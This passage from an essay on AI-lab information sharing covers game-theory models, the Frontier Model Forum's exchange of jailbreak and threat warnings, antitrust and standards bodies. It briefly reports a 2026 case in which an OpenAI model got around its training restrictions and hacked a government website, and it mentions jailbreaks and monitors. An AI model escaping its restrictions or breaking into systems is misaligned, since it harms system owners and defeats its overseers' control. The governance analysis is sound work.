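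A funder could define some AI safety tasks almost as precisely, such as finding an attack that gets past a particular safeguard or building a monitor that catches a set share of known incidents. Writing the rules for a prize on whether a future model will behave well when nobody is watching would be much harder. A funder could name a panel to decide later, but researchers would then be betting on the panel's opinion as well as on their own work.

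As in the race models, a single large prize gives teams a reason to hide their progress, so a funder may prefer to pay for useful steps along the way. In the detector project, the funder might reward the first team to publish a reliable set of labelled logs, and later the team whose detector does best on incidents no entrant has seen. The team that labelled the logs would then be paid even if another team's detector won.

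## Keeping a pool supplied when members can free-ride

A funder can make sharing a condition of its grants, but frontier laboratories pay for most of their own research. If they want a pool of warnings about attacks, flaws and dangerous capabilities, they have to find other ways to keep each other contributing.

Individual credit doesn't help much in a confidential exchange, because members get almost no public recognition and r in the sharing inequality is therefore close to zero. Credit also tends to go to whoever finds something first, while an exchange also needs other companies to confirm that a known attack works on their models too. A company that takes warnings and never sends any loses only the thanks it would have received, and it may not value them.

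### Would a laboratory share if its rivals did?

Suppose two laboratories each hold warnings about attacks on AI models. A laboratory gains 6 from receiving its rival's warnings and pays 2 in staff time and legal risk to send its own (the numbers are invented). Its payoffs are:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory shares | 4 | −2 |
| Laboratory withholds | 6 | 0 |

Each laboratory gets 2 more by withholding, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two research teams described earlier. Both therefore withhold and get 0.

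Now suppose that a serious accident at either laboratory would turn the public against both, and that they can prevent one only if each has the other's warnings. Preventing it is worth another 3 to each, so mutual sharing brings 7 and the other payoffs stay the same. A laboratory now does best by sharing if its rival shares (7 against 6) and by withholding if its rival withholds (0 against −2). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the chance that the rival shares, sharing pays when

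7p − 2(1 − p) > 6p

which means that p must be above two-thirds.

Laboratories in an assurance game mostly need reasons to trust each other. If each lost half as much by sending a warning, the confidence it needs that the other will share would fall from two-thirds to one-third. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would withhold even if it were certain its rival would share, and halving the loss wouldn't change that.

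Trust is also harder to build in a larger group. If one silent member is enough to let an accident happen, a laboratory that is 90% sure each of five others will share can be only 59% sure that all five will.

Members' responses to learning how much the others have contributed would be better evidence of which game the laboratories are in than their public statements. A company that promises to share if others do may mean it, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by making the same promise, so the promise can't show which game they are in. The host of an exchange could tell members how much the others have contributed, at a randomly chosen time for each member. In an assurance game, members should submit more warnings after learning that the others have contributed a lot, and fewer after learning that they have contributed little.

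Even this test is imperfect, because members in a prisoner's dilemma may also reciprocate if they fear losing future warnings. The clearest case would be a company that still shares when it is about to leave the exchange or when nobody could notice its silence. Such a company probably isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

AI companies' public record on cooperation is mixed. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it would admit embedded assessors without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed with its own promise. The same article reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products. Yet Meta has signed an agreement to exchange warnings with its rivals. A company may see setting standards as a prisoner's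 dilemma but sharing warnings as an assurance game.

### Five ways to change the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the best-known argument for cooperation of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They worry that companies that would all prefer to release safe systems may still rush, because each expects a rival to get to market first. They use "cooperation" to mean taking proper precautions while continuing to compete.

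OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarises the paper and lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the assurance game:

| Factor | Effect in the game | Example in OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Raises the 7 | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to compare methods |
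| Low exposure | Makes the −2 less bad | The EU bans products with lead solder, so a firm that ignores the rule can't undercut the others there |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 6 | A non-standard USB plug fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 0 | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies created a body to inspect their plants |

Trust alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, but the other factors can turn it into a different game. If a company gained 3 instead of 6 by withholding while its rival shared, for example, sharing would be the better choice whenever the rival shared. OpenAI also warns that both cooperation and its breakdown can be self-reinforcing, since one company's broken promise gives the others a reason to break theirs.

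The paper recommends spreading accurate beliefs about the risks and the chances of cooperation, doing joint research, opening AI development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that keep high standards. Public praise is one such reward, so credit is only a small part of the plan.

The argument is most convincing for failures that the public would notice and blame on the whole industry. It is weaker for a flaw that stays inside one company, because other companies share little of the harm. It also depends on companies being able to see whether their rivals are keeping their word, and it is easier to check what solder a rival uses than to detect a warning it didn't share.

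### Publishing capability findings to slow a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning. A catastrophe at any laboratory eliminates the potential gains of all of them.

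In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They face a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common limit on research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

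The laboratories race because each demands a large safety benefit before it will accept delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up over time (a total of 1.39 is equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe). A racing laboratory accepts another month only if that reduces the total by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only r, or 0.0025.

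Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the second term would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone forward, so each would bear the full danger it created, and Nr would shrink to r. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common limit.

This reverses the usual advice to share safety findings and guard capability findings. It also differs from the race models described earlier, in which sharing gets everyone to the finish sooner. One reason is that those models include no danger. Another is that Gan averages the laboratories' published research instead of adding it up, so three laboratories that pool their work advance no faster than one working at the same intensity. In practice, pooling would probably speed them up.

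Gan calls the result a benchmark and acknowledges that publication would need to be enforced. A laboratory that withheld one good idea would regain its head start, so publishing capability findings looks like another prisoner's dilemma. The model also leaves out that real releases are delayed and reach foreign competitors.

The paper derives no equivalent result for publishing safety findings, and says only that the effects differ. Its nearest calculation assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive at every laboratory. If the laboratories kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

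If sharing safety findings had the same effect as making research more productive, it would still be worth doing, but it would improve safety less than the laboratories expected. The model holds the laboratories' safety research effort fixed, so it can't show whether sharing would also lead them to do less of it.

A laboratory that slows down by itself achieves much less than a common limit would. When one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from limiting all three. Each laboratory would gain by speeding up again if the others kept to the limit, so a voluntary pledge on speed would not last. Exchanging warnings about attacks should be easier to sustain, since a laboratory gives up much less by sending a warning.

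### Making free-riding expensive

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group often won't pay for something everyone gets, even when all of them would benefit. They have to be coerced or offered a selective benefit, meaning one that only contributors receive. The American Medical Association, for example, lobbied on behalf of all doctors but offered its members a journal and help with malpractice claims.

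Access to warnings can itself be the selective benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a laboratory that withholds its warnings has a probability d of losing access to its rival's. If the rival shares, withholding is then worth 6(1 − d) and sharing is worth 4, so sharing is better when d is above one-third. An access rule can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but the members still need to trust each other enough to start sharing.

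The threat of excluding members who don't contribute is weakest for the most urgent warnings. If a member learns of an easy way to get several companies' models to give instructions for a biological weapon, it will want every company to fix the flaw, including one that has never contributed. An exchange could therefore send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve less urgent benefits, such as collections of test prompts, for contributors.

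A minimum contribution would stop members from keeping their access by sending one trivial warning a year. But a quota of ten warnings would tempt a company to report one flaw as ten, and a company with few flaws to report would have to invent some or leave. The host could instead count only warnings that led another member to change something. That would reward useful reports, although members might be slow to admit that a rival had helped them.

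In a matched exchange, each party hands over its material only when the other does. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they tested each other's models. Matching works well for two companies with comparable material, but six companies would need 15 separate exchanges to cover every pair, and a leading laboratory may have no partner with anything as valuable to offer. Companies also can't judge a secret's value before they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to give anything in return.

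A neutral host can solve that last problem by holding both parties' material, checking that each contribution is worth having, and releasing both together. Like the neutral body suggested earlier for incident reports, it can also match duplicates and count contributions without revealing names, but it can't count material that members withhold.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. Successful ones usually monitored their own members closely and used graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated or serious offences. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

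An AI exchange could similarly begin with a private reminder, then delay the member's access to less urgent material, and suspend the member only if it kept withholding. A small first penalty suits cases where a company may have misjudged what it should share. Monitoring is harder than in Törbel, where anyone can count the cows on the mountain, because members can't see a warning that another member hasn't shared.

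Audits could reveal when a member withholds findings. Suppose a laboratory finds 20 flaws that it should share, and an auditor checks five of them at random. If the laboratory has withheld 15, the auditor will almost certainly notice. If it has withheld only the two most embarrassing, the auditor has a 45% chance of catching at least one. These checks require the laboratory to keep a full list of what it found and let the auditor see it. Embedded assessors already have some of the necessary access, and could do the checks if their contracts allowed it.

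Legislators can also compel companies to contribute, including those that would never join voluntarily. Existing laws do this for some serious incidents. A legal duty is less suitable for early warnings, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a half-understood weakness was important enough to share.

### What happened in cybersecurity

Companies began pooling information about computer attacks long before they worried about AI models. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that could learn from each other's security work. In their model, each firm spent less on its own security when the others shared, though the group could still end up safer. Without a further incentive, each firm would try to free-ride on the others and refuse to share.

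Lower spending can leave laboratories better or worse off. Suppose six laboratories each find 10 flaws a year working alone. After joining an exchange, each searches half as much and finds five. If everyone shares, each laboratory learns of 30 flaws when all the findings are different, but only five, half as many as before it joined, when they all find the same ones.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when firms sell similar products, and larger firms benefit more from it.

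This seems encouraging for AI laboratories, which are large and sell similar chatbots. But the model is about protecting sales from security breaches, not a race to build a more capable product. The two papers also make different predictions about spending. If laboratories published what they spend on testing for flaws, outsiders could see whether that spending rose or fell after the laboratories joined an exchange.

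Evidence about who contributes is thin because sharing centres rarely publish a breakdown by member. One exception is Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government service through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attacks. In *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (2024) reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and attributed the decline to one federal agency that stopped contributing. A pool can therefore look well supplied even when one member contributes nearly everything in it.

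Members can contribute unevenly without anyone cheating. Olson expected the largest members of a group to supply more than their share, because they gain the most from the result. A company with a billion users will probably see more attacks than one with a million, and has more to lose from each. But if that company leaves, the pool will quickly shrink to the little that the others supply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

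The Frontier Model Forum runs the most important exchange of this kind between AI companies. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. All six member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. They can share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) or a way to corrupt its training data.
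- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern could cause large-scale harm. Examples include helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and acting without human control.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out nine purposes for which recipients may use the information. These include detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models, planning for incidents and doing safety research. Companies may also use it to create training data that corrects a known safety problem. All nine uses must serve safety or security, but this limit can be hard to enforce. For example, a company that learns how a rival's model finds software flaws might use the lesson to build a better safety test, then notice that the test also helps it train a model that is better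 at programming.

The narrow scope lets the Forum bring together the teams that work on a particular danger and avoid sending them warnings they can't use. These teams are more likely to keep contributing than company representatives on a general mailing list.

In its progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. They also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum calls its first year of results "promising" and says that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies. These benefits are plausible, and collections of jailbreaks are useful to any company that wants to check its own filters.

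But the Forum has published no figures on how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or how many companies contributed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted soon after the agreement that very few details about how it worked were public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members contribute or whether the exchange depends on one company's goodwill.

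The earliest examples provide little evidence about free-riding. Before the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on threats. This probably helped the warnings reach the right people, but both companies had already decided to publish and could expect public credit for it. Companies have less reason to send a competitor an embarrassing secret, and these examples don't show whether they would.

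With only six members, a full table of contributions might reveal confidential information. The Forum could instead publish the total number of warnings, the share that came from the largest contributor and the number of members that sent none. An outside auditor could check the figures. Members would learn whether the others were contributing, which is what an assurance game requires, and outsiders could judge whether the exchange works.

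### Sharing a warning without reporting it

The Forum argues that joining an exchange should not expose a company to reporting duties, because companies would otherwise "rationally limit what they share". A company that only partly understands a strange result may be willing to ask competitors whether they have seen it too, but it will be less willing if the question could start a regulatory investigation.

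The objection is that this protects members from oversight as well as from needless paperwork. Six companies could all know that their models share a dangerous flaw while regulators, smaller developers and the public know nothing about it. The companies would also decide for themselves when a warning was serious enough to report.

A recent case in Australia shows the risk of letting companies decide when to report incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and hacked into a government website that held health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The Forum's agreement didn't cause the delay, but under the Forum's preferred design, OpenAI could have warned five competitors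 in June and still not told the government until September.

The two aims are easier to reconcile if a duty to report depends on what happened, not on whether the company discussed it with others. A company would have to report a break-in even if it had never mentioned the incident to its rivals, while asking them about an unexplained test result would create no new duty. The company would still face some risk, because a dated warning could show when its staff first knew about a problem. The narrow safe harbour described earlier, which stops officials from using a report itself as evidence, could cover such warnings too.

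Australia may have to settle this question soon. In November it announced plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement includes nothing about limits on how officials may use the reports. But a government review published the same day recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and the government accepted its recommendations.

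### What competition law allows

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation may discourage safety work even if the companies would eventually be cleared. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024.

Exchanging warnings about attacks is probably the kind of cooperation with the least antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Sharing information about prices, output, customers or strategic plans is riskier. Two of the Forum's categories, vulnerabilities and threats, seem close to what the 2014 statement covers. Capabilities of concern fit less well, because telling a rival what an unreleased model can do may also reveal when a company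 plans to launch it and how far ahead it is.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared them to digging a moat against new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, also said the law already permits legitimate safety work.

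Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems and about cyber and biological threats, among other things. The exemption could reassure cautious lawyers. The Justice Department could offer similar reassurance through its existing procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance. It is also reportedly considering new guidance.

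An agreement to slow down would be much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities could treat one as a pact to restrict output or hold back innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover it only in part. In Gan's model, a pledge on speed works only if it binds everyone, but a binding agreement between competitors is what worries antitrust lawyers most. Specialists still disagree about how the law should treat such agreements. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked contributors whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or get special protection.

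Rules against free-riding can create antitrust problems. If leading companies share valuable information only with those that meet a high minimum contribution, a smaller rival may say that the real purpose is to keep it out. Mondaq's advice to companies includes checking whether a collaboration could exclude competitors. An exclusion would be easier to defend if an independent host decided it using published criteria than if the companies that benefit voted on it.

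### A standards body and the companies outside it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to go further than an exchange and create a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three were developing a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they planned to start without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

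In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) describes plans for standards on testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. If every company used the same definition of an incident, members of an exchange could compare what they had shared, and certified auditors could check for omissions.

The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong. A federal agency supervises FINRA, and the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan notes that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. Unless a law requires membership, an expelled AI company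 could keep selling its models.

Membership is also undecided. 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of openly available models were not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, though they might have to meet the standards later. Some people in the industry feared this would create a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with those laboratories, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair.

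The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a broader alternative, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure such as power and banking. Organisations that use AI could contribute what they see without admitting flaws in their own products. But they would know much less than a frontier laboratory about how a model behaves during training, so the centre could add to the Forum's exchange but not replace it.

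The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. University researchers and small developers will probably have to wait longer. Security is a good reason for caution. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking material in a year, an exchange with six members would have about a 6% chance of a leak, and one with 60 about a 45% chance.

But outsiders have something to offer, because university researchers discover and publish many attacks on AI models. Strictly limiting access to contributors would also hurt small developers that have too few staff to find new flaws and so most need warnings. An exchange could send them the fix without the method of attack, and accept other kinds of contribution in return. The university team from the earlier example would have no warnings to trade, but it could run its detector on logs that members provide in confidence,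 and might find problems they had missed.
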